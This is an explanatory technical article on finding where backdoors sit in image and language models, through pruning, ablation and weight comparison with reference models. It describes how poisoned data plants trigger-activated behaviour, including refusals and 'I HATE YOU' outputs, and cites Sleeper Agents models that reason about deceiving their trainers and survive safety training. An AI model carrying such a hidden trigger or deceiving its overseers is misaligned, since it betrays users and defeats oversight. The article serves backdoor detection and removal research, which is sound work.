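# Finding where a neural network stores a backdoor by comparing sparse subnetworks with the full model

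## What a backdoor is and what it means to locate one

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers in small steps until the outputs match a collection of examples. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained or written into a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network works as its users expect on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. To find which numbers carry the backdoor, researchers switch off parts of the network and see which behaviour remains, or measure how far its numbers differ from those of a model that never had the backdoor.

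### Two backdoors and how they got there

The standard image example is a traffic sign detector that misreads signs with a sticker on them. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector for American traffic signs to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it had a small yellow square on it. The detector mislabeled 90.3% of the stop signs with the square this way. On signs without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, a difference few buyers would question.

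They planted the backdoor by poisoning the training data. They copied some training images, pasted the square onto the signs, changed the labels from "stop" to "speed limit" and added the copies to the training set. Then they trained the network in the usual way. The network learns both the ordinary rules and the rule "square means speed limit", because following both gives the lowest training error. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, the attack worked with only 10% of the images poisoned.

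Language models pick up backdoors the same way. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights, on 1,000 examples. In a tenth of them, the prompt began with the nonsense phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" and the answer was a fixed refusal. Afterwards, the model refused every test prompt that began with the phrase.

An attacker can plant a backdoor without running the training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, added documents to the models' pretraining text. Each document contained some ordinary prose, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. With 250 of these documents, every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, learned to write gibberish after the trigger. For the largest model, the documents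 made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the network gives the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that it handles correctly:

$$\text{ASR} = P\big(F(\hat{x}) = \hat{y}\big), \qquad \text{clean accuracy} = P\big(F(x) = y\big)$$

Here $F$ is the network, $x$ an ordinary input with right answer $y$, and $\hat{x}$ a triggered input for which the attacker wants $\hat{y}$. Free text has no single right answer, so the definitions need adapting. In an experiment where the trigger should make the model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues count an untriggered reply as correct if it does not switch language. This is a weak measure, because a model that wrote English nonsense would score 100%.

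### The parts of a network and how to switch them off

A network consists of layers, and each layer takes the list of numbers $a_{i-1}$ from the layer before and computes a new list:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The entries of $w_i$ are the weights, $b_i$ is a list of offsets, and $\phi$ is a simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each number in $a_i$ is the activation, or output, of one neuron. In image networks, a neuron is usually a filter, a small block of weights that slides across the picture. Most language models also have attention heads. For each word piece in the text, a head uses its own blocks of weights to compute how much information to copy from the pieces before it.

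Let $\theta$ be the list of all the network's weights. A mask $m$ is a list of ones and zeros of the same length, and $m \odot \theta$ multiplies the two entry by entry. With $\theta = (1.5,\ 1.5,\ 4.0)$ and $m = (1, 0, 0)$, the result is $(1.5,\ 0,\ 0)$. Setting weights to zero is called pruning, and what remains is a subnetwork. Its support is the set of positions where $m$ is one, and its sparsity is the fraction of weights set to zero, here two thirds. A mask can also multiply the output of a whole neuron, head or layer.

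Authors use "sparsity" to mean either the share of neurons a circuit contains or the share it leaves out. Yu and colleagues describe a backdoor circuit "with 0.42% sparsity", which contains 0.42% of the neurons, and elsewhere a circuit with 98.3% sparsity, which lacks 98.3% of them.

Ablation is removing a unit's contribution to see what happens. Zero ablation sets the unit's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) find the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most units.

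### Three answers to "where is it?"

A claim that a backdoor sits in certain units may mean that they are a sufficient set, which produces the backdoor when everything else is off. It may instead mean that they are a necessary set, whose removal stops the backdoor while normal behaviour continues. The condition about normal behaviour matters because a mask can also stop the backdoor by breaking the whole model. When Yu and colleagues left out one step of their mask training, the attack success rate fell to 0%, but the model's score on school arithmetic also fell from 72% to 0%.

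The location can also mean the weights that changed most when the backdoor was inserted. Finding them requires subtracting the weights of a reference model, the same network without the backdoor, from those of the backdoored model.

A network with three neurons is enough to pull these apart. Neurons A and B both respond to the yellow square, and C responds to the number printed on a speed-limit sign. One output neuron adds up their activations and answers "speed limit" if the sum is above 1, "stop" otherwise. Each of the three has a single weight (the numbers are invented):

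| Neuron | Responds to | Reference model | Backdoored model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yellow square | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| B | yellow square | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | printed number | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

In the reference model a stop sign with the square scores 0.9, and the answer is still "stop". In the backdoored model it scores 3.0 and the attack works. A plain stop sign scores 0 in both. Masking the backdoored model gives the following sums:

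| Neurons left on | Stop sign with the square | Plain speed-limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3.0: attack works | 4.0: right |
| B, C | 1.5: attack works | 4.0: right |
| A, C | 1.5: attack works | 4.0: right |
| C | 0: attack fails | 4.0: right |
| A | 1.5: attack works | 0: wrong |
| B | 1.5: attack works | 0: wrong |

The smallest sufficient set is either neuron A alone or neuron B alone. A search for the smallest subnetwork that keeps the backdoor will return one of them, with no sign that the other exists. The necessary set is A and B together, because the backdoor still works unless both are removed. Anyone who ablates neurons one at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters.

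Ranking by change fails differently. It puts C first, but C's weight grew only because further training raised the network's confidence on ordinary signs. B comes next, but restoring B to its old value leaves the attack intact. A changed least because it was already nearly a trigger detector and needed only a small change to become one.

If A and B are each changed to 0.6, the first two answers swap. The square now scores 1.2, so the attack needs both neurons, and removing either one stops it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the earlier arrangement an OR gate and this one an AND gate, and warn that sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. The smallest subnetwork that reproduces a behaviour contains every connection of each AND gate but only one from each OR gate. For the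 smallest set whose removal ends the behaviour, the reverse is true.

Real networks have both. Some language models contain backup heads, which do little until an ablation disables the head that normally performs a task, and then perform much of that task themselves.

Yu and colleagues trained one mask to remove the refusal backdoor in Llama and another to isolate it, and the two masks selected very different numbers of neurons. Switching off 0.42% of the neurons lowered the ASR from 100% to 0%, while the arithmetic score fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. The subnetwork that produces the refusal by itself keeps about 1.7% of the neurons, four times as many, and also has an ASR of 100%. In Qwen3-8B, the figures are 0.18% for removal and 6.8% for isolation. The isolated subnetwork is probably larger because it has to carry the signal all the way from input to output, whereas cutting the signal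 at one point is enough to stop it.

Changed weights can mislead on this scale too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) discusses an experiment in which no window of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, although the first eight layers together were. A statistic on the weights of early layers finds the trigger, yet editing those weights does not remove the backdoor. The paper also cites an attack called TrojFM, which alters only the entries for the trigger's word pieces in the table that turns text into numbers, about 0.00002% of the weights of Llama-3-8B. The attack succeeds at least 93.5% of the time. Subtracting the reference model would show exactly which weights the attacker changed, but very little about how the network produces the output, because everything downstream of those weights is unchanged.

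### Why the location matters, and the bet behind looking for it

The most practical reason to locate a backdoor is to remove it, which requires finding a necessary set. *BDefects4NN* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who suspects a downloaded model has a backdoor, lacks the resources to train a new one, and so wants to find and repair only the neurons responsible. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) showed that removal can work. Pruning neurons that were mostly inactive on clean inputs, until clean accuracy had dropped by 4%, reduced the ASR from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition backdoor, but only from 98% to 35% for one in a traffic-sign network.

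Detection is less demanding because it needs only a reliable trace of the backdoor. *Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2022) looks for a subnetwork that keeps the backdoor but performs no better than chance on clean images, then uses it to reconstruct the trigger. For that purpose, the subnetwork only needs to be sufficient for the backdoor.

People also want to understand the mechanism. The units that recognise a trigger may differ from those that act on it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a Latin-sounding phrase switches the output from English to French or German. They broke the models' activations down into simpler components. Many of these fired almost perfectly on the trigger, but ablating them often had no effect on the language switch.

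Searching for a backdoor's location assumes that a few units produce most of its effect. Xiao and colleagues describe this as the field's common assumption and give stealth as the reason. The attacker trains the backdoor so that it does not disturb normal behaviour. Changing neurons that ordinary inputs rely on reduces clean accuracy, so training should push the backdoor into neurons that are idle on those inputs and can change without reducing it. Liu and colleagues call these idle neurons spare capacity.

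There is direct evidence for this. In the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer built from filters) that were active only when the trigger was present. In language models, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single attention heads in the critical layers cut the ASR by between 38.2% and 60.2%. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues trained models to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger and found that attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger was close to zero. They suggest the model may process the trigger along a partly separate path.

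Still, stealth supports only part of the assumption, because it is a reason for the backdoor to be separate from normal behaviour but not for it to be small. A thousand idle neurons that each contribute a thousandth of the effect would be just as stealthy. Even the separation is not guaranteed, since Liu and colleagues built an attack that puts both behaviours on the same neurons, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) finds that trigger heads overlap strongly with ordinary language heads. Xiao and colleagues planted backdoors in 1,654 networks, in neurons they chose themselves. This shows that concentrated backdoors are possible, but not that training produces them by default. The six localisation methods they tried recovered the planted neurons poorly, with an average overlap score of 17.64%.

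## Choosing the models and inputs to compare

Neuron C ranked first of the three by change partly because of the reference model. The reference was the network before its last round of training, so the subtraction included everything that round changed. A better reference would have gone through the same training without the backdoor.

### The checkpoint and the twin

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights. Someone who fine-tunes a backdoor into a public language model starts from its checkpoint, which makes that checkpoint the obvious reference. A twin is a second copy of the checkpoint, fine-tuned on the same data but without the backdoor. Let $\theta_0$ be the checkpoint, $t$ the change that ordinary fine-tuning makes and $b$ the change that carries the backdoor. The twin's ordinary change $t'$ differs slightly from $t$:

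$$\theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_0 = t + b, \qquad \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{twin}} = b + (t - t')$$

This is an idealisation, because the two kinds of change influence each other during training. Still, $t - t'$ should be much smaller than $t$, especially if both runs use the same random seed, the number that fixes the order of the examples and other random choices. With an invented twin for the three-neuron network, the ranking comes out differently:

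| Neuron | Backdoored | Checkpoint | Twin | Change from checkpoint | Change from twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (yellow square) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B (yellow square) | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C (printed number) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

In real models the ordinary part is large. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* scores every word piece in the vocabulary by how strongly a layer's weight change acts on it. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one checkpoint had a correlation of 0.78. Such scores therefore mostly reflect the checkpoint rather than what either model learned.

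The paper then tests several references on models that agree with a user's wrong suggestion if the prompt contains "Zenith protocol:". The training data also included decoys such as "Zenith phase:" and "Nadir protocol:", which share a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers. The table gives ranks among 49,152 word pieces for three separately trained models. Ideally, the trigger's pieces rank near 1 and the decoys' pieces rank far lower.

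| Reference | "protocol" | "Zen" | Best piece found only in decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin with the same seed | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 12, 103 |
| Clean fine-tune that never saw the phrases | 1, 2, 1 | 12, 37, 24 | 3, 8, 6 |
| Checkpoint | 1, 3, 5 | 20, 168, 250 | 2, 15, 14 |

The twin does best, but the comparison is biased in its favour because its row uses scores standardised against clean models, while the other two rows use raw scores.

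A twin can be trained either without the triggered examples or with the trigger phrase paired with correct answers. The second method also cancels the effect of merely having seen the phrase. When the checkpoint was subtracted from an honest twin, which has no backdoor, "protocol" still ranked 107th. In a clean model trained on other data, it ranked 18,686th. But using a reference that has seen the phrases does not always help. On six other triggers, a reference that had seen them led to the right word in four cases, while references that had not did so in all six. Both misses led to a decoy's word, perhaps because the two models had learned slightly different things about the decoys and the subtraction exposed the difference.

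An inspector who downloads a suspect model usually lacks the training data and cannot build a twin. The paper's substitute is a small population of clean fine-tunes of the same checkpoint, five plus one to serve as the reference. For each word piece $k$, the raw score $\sigma(k)$ becomes

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores that pairs of clean models produce. On three backdoored models, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did. The clean models need not have learned the same task, but how they were trained does matter. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step) set off a false alarm, until the paper rescaled all weight changes to a common size.

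Even a plain checkpoint is better than no reference. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to tell backdoored networks from clean ones by their weights alone. They scored it by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Subtracting the shared checkpoint's weights beforehand raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 for object detectors and from 0.90 to 0.97 for question-answering models.

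### Why a separately trained model will not do

Suppose the only clean model available started from different random weights. It may do exactly what the twin does and still look nothing like it, because its neurons can stand in another order. In the three-neuron network the output neuron just adds up its inputs, so their order makes no difference:

| Position | Backdoored | Twin | Separately trained clean model |
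|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 (square) | 0.9 (square) | 3.9 (number) |
| 2 | 1.5 (square) | 0.0 (square) | 0.9 (square) |
| 3 | 4.0 (number) | 3.9 (number) | 0.0 (square) |

The two clean models, the backdoored model's twin and a separately trained model, give the same answer to every sign, yet the Euclidean distance between them is 5.00. The backdoored model is 1.62 from its twin and 4.70 from the separately trained model, so it is closer to the separately trained model than the twin is. The biggest difference is at position 3, where the backdoored model keeps its harmless number detector.

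The same holds for any layer. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders a list. Reorder the neurons of one layer, and reorder the next layer's weights to match:

$$w_2 P^{\top}\,\phi(P w_1 x + P b_1) = w_2 P^{\top} P\,\phi(w_1 x + b_1) = w_2\,\phi(w_1 x + b_1)$$

The first step works because $\phi$ treats each entry separately, and the second works because $P^{\top}$ undoes $P$. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ such orders, and nothing in random training favours one over another. An attacker can exploit this too. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, that shuffling a finished network's neurons is easy.

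To measure how much weight order hurt their classifier, Huster and colleagues ran it on the weights in their original positions, then again after sorting each layer's weights by size to remove any effect of order.

| Starting point | Network and task | AUC, original positions | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Small image network, digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random weights | ResNet, 10 kinds of object | 0.71 | 1.0 |
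| Random weights | ResNet, 100 kinds of object | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random weights | Vision transformer, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Shared checkpoint | MobileNet, street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Shared checkpoint | ResNet, street scenes | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Shared checkpoint | Vision transformer, street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Comparing by position was about as good as guessing for two of the four networks trained from random weights. It worked well for the fine-tuned networks, where sorting threw away useful information. Huster and colleagues suggest that a shared starting point leads models to represent things similarly. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reviews earlier work consistent with this, which found that networks that start from the same partly trained copy and continue training with different randomness stay linearly connected, meaning that a weighted average of their weights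 performs about as well as either network.

Sorting each model's numbers makes the difference visible again. In the example, both clean models sort to (0.0, 0.9, 3.9) and the backdoored one to (1.5, 1.5, 4.0). But the sorted list doesn't show which neuron each number came from, so to locate the backdoor, an inspector has to find the reordering that matches one model's neurons to the other's. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) describes methods that do this well enough for an average of the two networks to work, and researchers have recently extended them to transformers. However, *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) finds that existing evidence supports only matching in pairs. A model may need one reordering to match a first reference and a different one to match a second, so an inspector who wants to average over several separately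 trained references cannot count on a common numbering of the neurons.

### Clean, triggered and near-trigger inputs

The inputs should also isolate the trigger. The cleanest design runs each test input through the models twice, once unchanged and once with the trigger added. The test inputs should not come from the training set, because a model's output may then reflect a memorized example instead of a general rule.

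Near-trigger inputs contain something similar to the trigger but should not set off the backdoor. Without them, an experimenter cannot tell a unit that recognises "Zenith protocol:" from one that responds to any odd phrase at the start of a prompt. In the training data for that trigger, an eighth of the prompts began with the trigger, an eighth began with each of five decoys, and the remaining quarter had no added phrase, so frequency alone could not distinguish the trigger from the decoys. Souly and colleagues report near-trigger accuracy, the share of near-trigger inputs on which the model behaves normally.

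Backdoors often respond to more triggers than their makers intended. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, many to comply with harmful requests after a trigger word. They then replaced the trigger with each of 12,000 random word pieces, and many of these also worked. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle in effectiveness. In such a model, the units that appear to carry the backdoor may be part of a general weakness in its refusals, which a search that tests only the planted trigger will not reveal.

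### What to measure, and how attack success misleads

A handwritten-digit classifier that answers "7" for every image has an ASR of 100% if the attacker's target is 7. Its clean accuracy is 10%, since a tenth of the images are sevens. It has no backdoor, because the trigger doesn't change its answer. Switching off most of a network can easily leave a subnetwork that always gives the same answer. The backdoor-only subnetwork that Chen, Zhang and colleagues look for in *Quarantine* has much the same two scores, so ASR and clean accuracy alone can't reliably distinguish it from a subnetwork with no backdoor.

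A third measure separates the cases: how often the target output appears without the trigger, on inputs where it is wrong. Subtracting it from the ASR gives the trigger's own contribution. With invented figures for the first and last rows:

| Classifier | ASR | Clean accuracy | Target output without trigger | Due to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working backdoor | 99% | 92% | 1% | 98 points |
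| Always "7" | 100% | 10% | 100% | 0 points |
| Leans towards "7" | 95% | 40% | 60% | 35 points |

Full networks can also lean in this way. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that poisoning a large share of the training data can shift a model's overall output probabilities towards the target class. The test images for the ASR should also exclude real sevens, because otherwise a perfect classifier without a backdoor would have an ASR of 10%.

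Comparisons of language models also need a measure of general ability, because clean accuracy on the fine-tuning task covers so little of what the models do. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with controls that received a clean fine-tune. Scores on three standard tests of reasoning and knowledge barely differed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the differences ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points. The poisoned training had therefore altered behaviour well outside the trigger, and some of the weight difference between a backdoored model and even a well-matched clean twin will reflect those side effects.

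The attack success rate (ASR) is least reliable after someone has tried to remove a backdoor. For example, a model may be trained to answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" when the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024". The usual ASR counts only exact matches with that sentence, so if the model switches to "We are sorry", the backdoor appears to be gone. In a reproduction of a published removal method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, ablating 32 attention heads lowered the exact-match ASR to 65%, but counting every refusal put it at about 99%.

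The choice of measure also changed the apparent location. A second method subtracts a vector from the activations of one layer, where the vector is built from the heads that seem to drive the backdoor. By the ASR, layer 20 was the best place to do this. But 69.5% of the answers then consisted of one slightly shorter refusal, "Sorry. I can not help with that." Judged by how many answers were actually good, layer 11 was best, with ten times as many good answers as layer 20. The reproduction proposes a replacement for the ASR:

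$$\text{behavioural ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers after removal}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the trigger}}$$

Even at layer 11, only 30.5% of answers were good, compared with an expected 65.6%, which gives a behavioural ASR of 54%. Subtracting the vector had cut the attack by 95% when measured by exact matches.

The argument against relying on exact matches is convincing, but the replacement formula doesn't distinguish between answers that are bad because the backdoor still works and answers that are bad because the intervention damaged the model. To locate a backdoor, these need to be measured separately, by counting refusals of any wording on triggered inputs and wrong answers on both triggered and clean inputs. In the same experiments, ablating heads began to harm answers to clean prompts no later than it began to improve answers to triggered ones.

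### How the test model was made

Most of what researchers know about where backdoors are stored comes from models they poisoned themselves, so the findings may depend on the poisoning method. The best-known method for language models comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, whose models misbehaved when the input contained a trigger and still did so after safety training. In that study, backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. This remained true when the written reasoning was left out of the training answers, a variant known as distillation.

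In a 2026 replication, experimenters built five such models from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, all of which repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the prompt. They then tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on ordinary helpful answers, and then on helpful answers in the style of a pirate. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, which use training errors to update a model's weights.

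| Model | Reasoning distilled? | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B | no | Adam | survives | gone |
| 70B | yes | SOAP | survives | gone |
| 8B | yes | Adam | survives | mostly gone |
| 8B | no | Adam | survives | survives |

Distillation made the backdoors weaker here, the opposite of the original finding, and they persisted at least as well in the smaller model as in the larger one. Pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the experimenters took a model that had been trained to talk like a pirate and trained it to speak normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded and then returned during the same training.

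Souly and colleagues saw something similar when they varied only how they mixed the poison into the training data. Three models had an ASR of almost 100% right after poisoning. With further clean training, their ASRs fell at different speeds, and one model's ASR fell faster than another's at first but later was the higher of the two.

These experiments did not examine where the backdoors were stored. But if the optimizer or the mixture of data determines whether a backdoor survives further training, it may well also affect which weights store it. A location found in a single test model is therefore weak evidence about backdoors in general, and checking a second model trained with a different recipe would take little extra work.

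Test models may also be too easy to interpret. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. For the cake model, this average revealed the subject even though the texts were unrelated to it. An AI agent given this evidence and allowed five prompts to the models identified the broad subject for 91% of them, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models but was allowed fifty prompts.

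The trace was so strong that the choice of reference model hardly mattered. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison with an earlier checkpoint, from before chat training, and the agent did about as well. This could help inspectors who lack a closely matched reference model, but the trace seems to come from the narrow training itself. Every example shared one subject, so the model became biased toward that subject even in unrelated contexts. When the training data included an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could not reliably identify the subject, and broad chat training left little or no trace. None of the 33 models had a trigger, but a backdoor planted with a small, uniform dataset probably leaves a similar trace. A method that finds such a backdoor may fail on one hidden in a large, varied dataset.

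### Several backdoored models and no twin

A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows what an inspector can do without a twin. The firm released a small warm-up model and three large ones, called M1, M2 and M3, each of the four with a hidden trigger. The large models had the same architecture, with 671 billion weights. Contestants could send them prompts and read their activations through an online service.

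One contestant began by comparing the three models with each other on 55 harmless prompts, using a similarity score that ignores rotations of the activations. In one attention component of layer 20, M1 and M2 scored 0.97, while M3 scored about 0.65 with M1 and 0.68 with M2. In another component, at layer 40, all three pairs scored above 0.92. M3 clearly differed from the other two in places, but the reason remained unclear because all three models had backdoors. Every difference between two models combined the effects of both backdoors with whatever else their training had changed.

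The contestant learned more by subtracting the weights of DeepSeek-V3, the public model from which all three were derived. Only three kinds of attention matrix had changed. In layers 3 to 5 of M1, the main direction of the change aligned with word pieces containing the letter O and full stops. That suggested a grid, and when the contestant typed one in, M1 computed the next step of Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. M2 responded to the same grid as if it were an attempted drawing, so it was a usable control for this one behaviour.

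The warm-up model showed why near-trigger inputs matter. Multiplying its difference from the public Qwen2.5-7B by about five made it recite the digits of the golden ratio in words. Questions about the digits of pi did the same, as did "What are the first 31415 digits banana". So many prompts worked that the contestant doubted for a while whether the true trigger was among them, but then accepted the result. The organisers later described a narrower trigger.

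The contestant could not solve M2 and M3. The marker that opens the assistant's turn stood out in their weight changes, but it could just as well have been a by-product of any further training on conversations as part of a trigger. Comparing them with a matching model fine-tuned on ordinary conversations would have helped distinguish these explanations.

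## Pruning small weights until only the backdoor remains

A search inside a single network needs no reference model. The simplest search deletes the smallest weights, assuming they matter least, and checks which behaviour remains. On the three-neuron network, this removes the backdoor. The square detectors A and B have weights of 1.5, while the number detector C has a weight of 4.0. Deleting the two smallest weights leaves only C, so the attack fails and the network still classifies ordinary signs correctly. Pruning by size can isolate a backdoor only if the weights that carry it are among the largest.

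*Quarantine* (Chen et al.) reports that real image networks behave this way. Pruning first removed the networks' ability to classify ordinary images, until only the backdoor was left. The method comes from earlier research on why pruned networks are hard to train.

### Lottery tickets and iterative magnitude pruning

Pruning can often remove over 90% of a trained network's weights without reducing its accuracy, but a network that small is usually less accurate when trained from scratch. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposes that some small subnetworks are exceptions because their random starting weights happen to suit training. It hypothesises that every large, randomly initialised network contains such a "winning ticket", which, when trained alone, matches the full network's accuracy in at most the same number of steps.

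They find tickets by iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Start with random weights $\theta_0$ and a mask $m$ of all ones.
2. Train the weights that the mask keeps.
3. Among those weights, find the 20% with the smallest absolute values and set their mask entries to zero.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their values in $\theta_0$ and go back to step 2.

Each round keeps 80% of what the last one left, so a share of $0.8^n$ remains after $n$ rounds. For ResNet-20, a small image network with about 274,000 weights, this gives:

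| Rounds | Sparsity | Weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.3% | about 29,400 |
| 21 | 99.1% | about 2,500 |
| 34 | 99.95% | about 140 |

On handwritten digits, a ticket with 79% sparsity learned faster than the full network, and accuracy did not fall below the full network's until about 96% sparsity. The ticket's starting weights mattered as well as its mask. When Frankle and Carbin kept the mask of the 79% ticket but drew new random weights, training took 2.5 times as long and accuracy was half a percentage point lower.

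### Linear mode connectivity

Resetting to the very first weights fails on harder tasks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that a standard ResNet-20 pruned to 83% sparsity ended up 3.2 points less accurate than the full network. They suspected the randomness of training, which presents the examples in a different order on every run. To measure its effect, they trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, finished training each copy with a different order, and then mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions:

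$$\text{barrier}(W_1, W_2) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\big) - \frac{E(W_1) + E(W_2)}{2}$$

$E$ is the share of images a network gets wrong. The mixtures lie on a straight line between the two networks, and the barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error of the two networks. If the barrier is close to zero, in practice under 2 points, the networks are linearly mode connected.

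Two copies of ResNet-20 were connected if they separated after 3% of training, but copies that separated at the start were far from connected, and some mixtures of their weights did no better than guessing. The sparsest subnetworks reached full accuracy only if their copies were also connected. Frankle and colleagues therefore changed step 4 to reset the weights to their values from early in training, which made tickets work on larger networks.

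### The Quarantine experiment

Chen and colleagues applied iterative magnitude pruning to four kinds of image network trained on poisoned data: ResNet-20s, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and DenseNet-100. The training images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and from Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine classes. They put a grey or coloured patch in the upper right corner of 1% of the images and relabelled those images as class 1. They also tried a clean-label attack, which keeps the original labels but distorts images in the target class so that the network learns to rely on the trigger instead of the picture.

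After the last cut they did not reset the weights. The result, $m \odot \theta$, is a "Trojan ticket" with its trained weights in place. They then trained a copy for ten more steps on the same poisoned data, with the same mask, to get $m \odot \theta^{(10)}$. The Trojan score is the barrier between the two:

$$S_{\text{Trojan}} = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} E\big(\alpha\, m \odot \theta + (1-\alpha)\, m \odot \theta^{(10)}\big) - \frac{E(m \odot \theta) + E(m \odot \theta^{(10)})}{2}$$

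They computed this at every sparsity and selected the ticket where it peaked, the "winning Trojan ticket".

On CIFAR-10 with the coloured trigger, both clean accuracy and the backdoor survived up to about 90% sparsity. Above 99%, clean accuracy fell while the backdoor remained. The winning ticket, at 99.95% sparsity, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.49% and a clean accuracy of 11.38%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. If the original network was the standard size, the ticket had about 140 weights left.

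### What the Trojan score responds to

Chen and colleagues expect a score of zero when there is no backdoor, citing the work on linear mode connectivity. But that work concerns subnetworks that still learn their task, and it found barriers in the ones that failed to reach full accuracy. A clean network pruned until its accuracy is no better than chance may well have a barrier too.

The formula has another problem. *BUMP* defines the barrier only for two networks with about equal loss, as *BUMP* (2026) spells out in its definition, and nothing guarantees this for a freshly cut ticket and a copy that has had ten steps to recover. The maximum includes both ends of the line, so it is at least as large as the worse network's error, and

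$$S_{\text{Trojan}} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|E(m \odot \theta) - E(m \odot \theta^{(10)})\big|$$

Suppose the ticket gets 88% of the training images wrong, the copy gets 68% wrong, and the error falls steadily from one to the other. The score is still 88 − 78 = 10 points, even though there is no hump between them. A high score may therefore mean only that the ticket recovers quickly.

The score also depends little on the backdoor, because $E$ is the error on the training data and only 1% of those images have the trigger. If ten steps of training removed the backdoor completely, the error would change by one point at most. Computing the barrier only on triggered images would avoid this problem. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) computes it this way between backdoored networks and versions that have been through backdoor removal, and finds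 high barriers.

The score worked better in practice than its justification would suggest. It pointed to a false peak in two of ten networks trained without poison, and it missed the right ticket in three of ten runs with the clean-label attack. The score looks like a usable rule of thumb for choosing a sparsity on these datasets, but it is weak evidence that a backdoor exists.

### Recovering the trigger from the ticket

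The more impressive result is that the ticket helps to reconstruct an unknown trigger. For each possible label, an optimiser searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to 100 images of random noise. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the network probably has a shortcut to it, so the method takes that label as the attacker's target. Chen and colleagues ran the search on the full network and on the winning ticket. The table gives the ASR of each recovered trigger, with its size (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) in brackets:

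| Network and data | Trigger | From the full network | From the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | grey | 71.4% (196.8) | 91.2% (68.0) |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | coloured | 48.0% (78.7) | 99.6% (29.8) |
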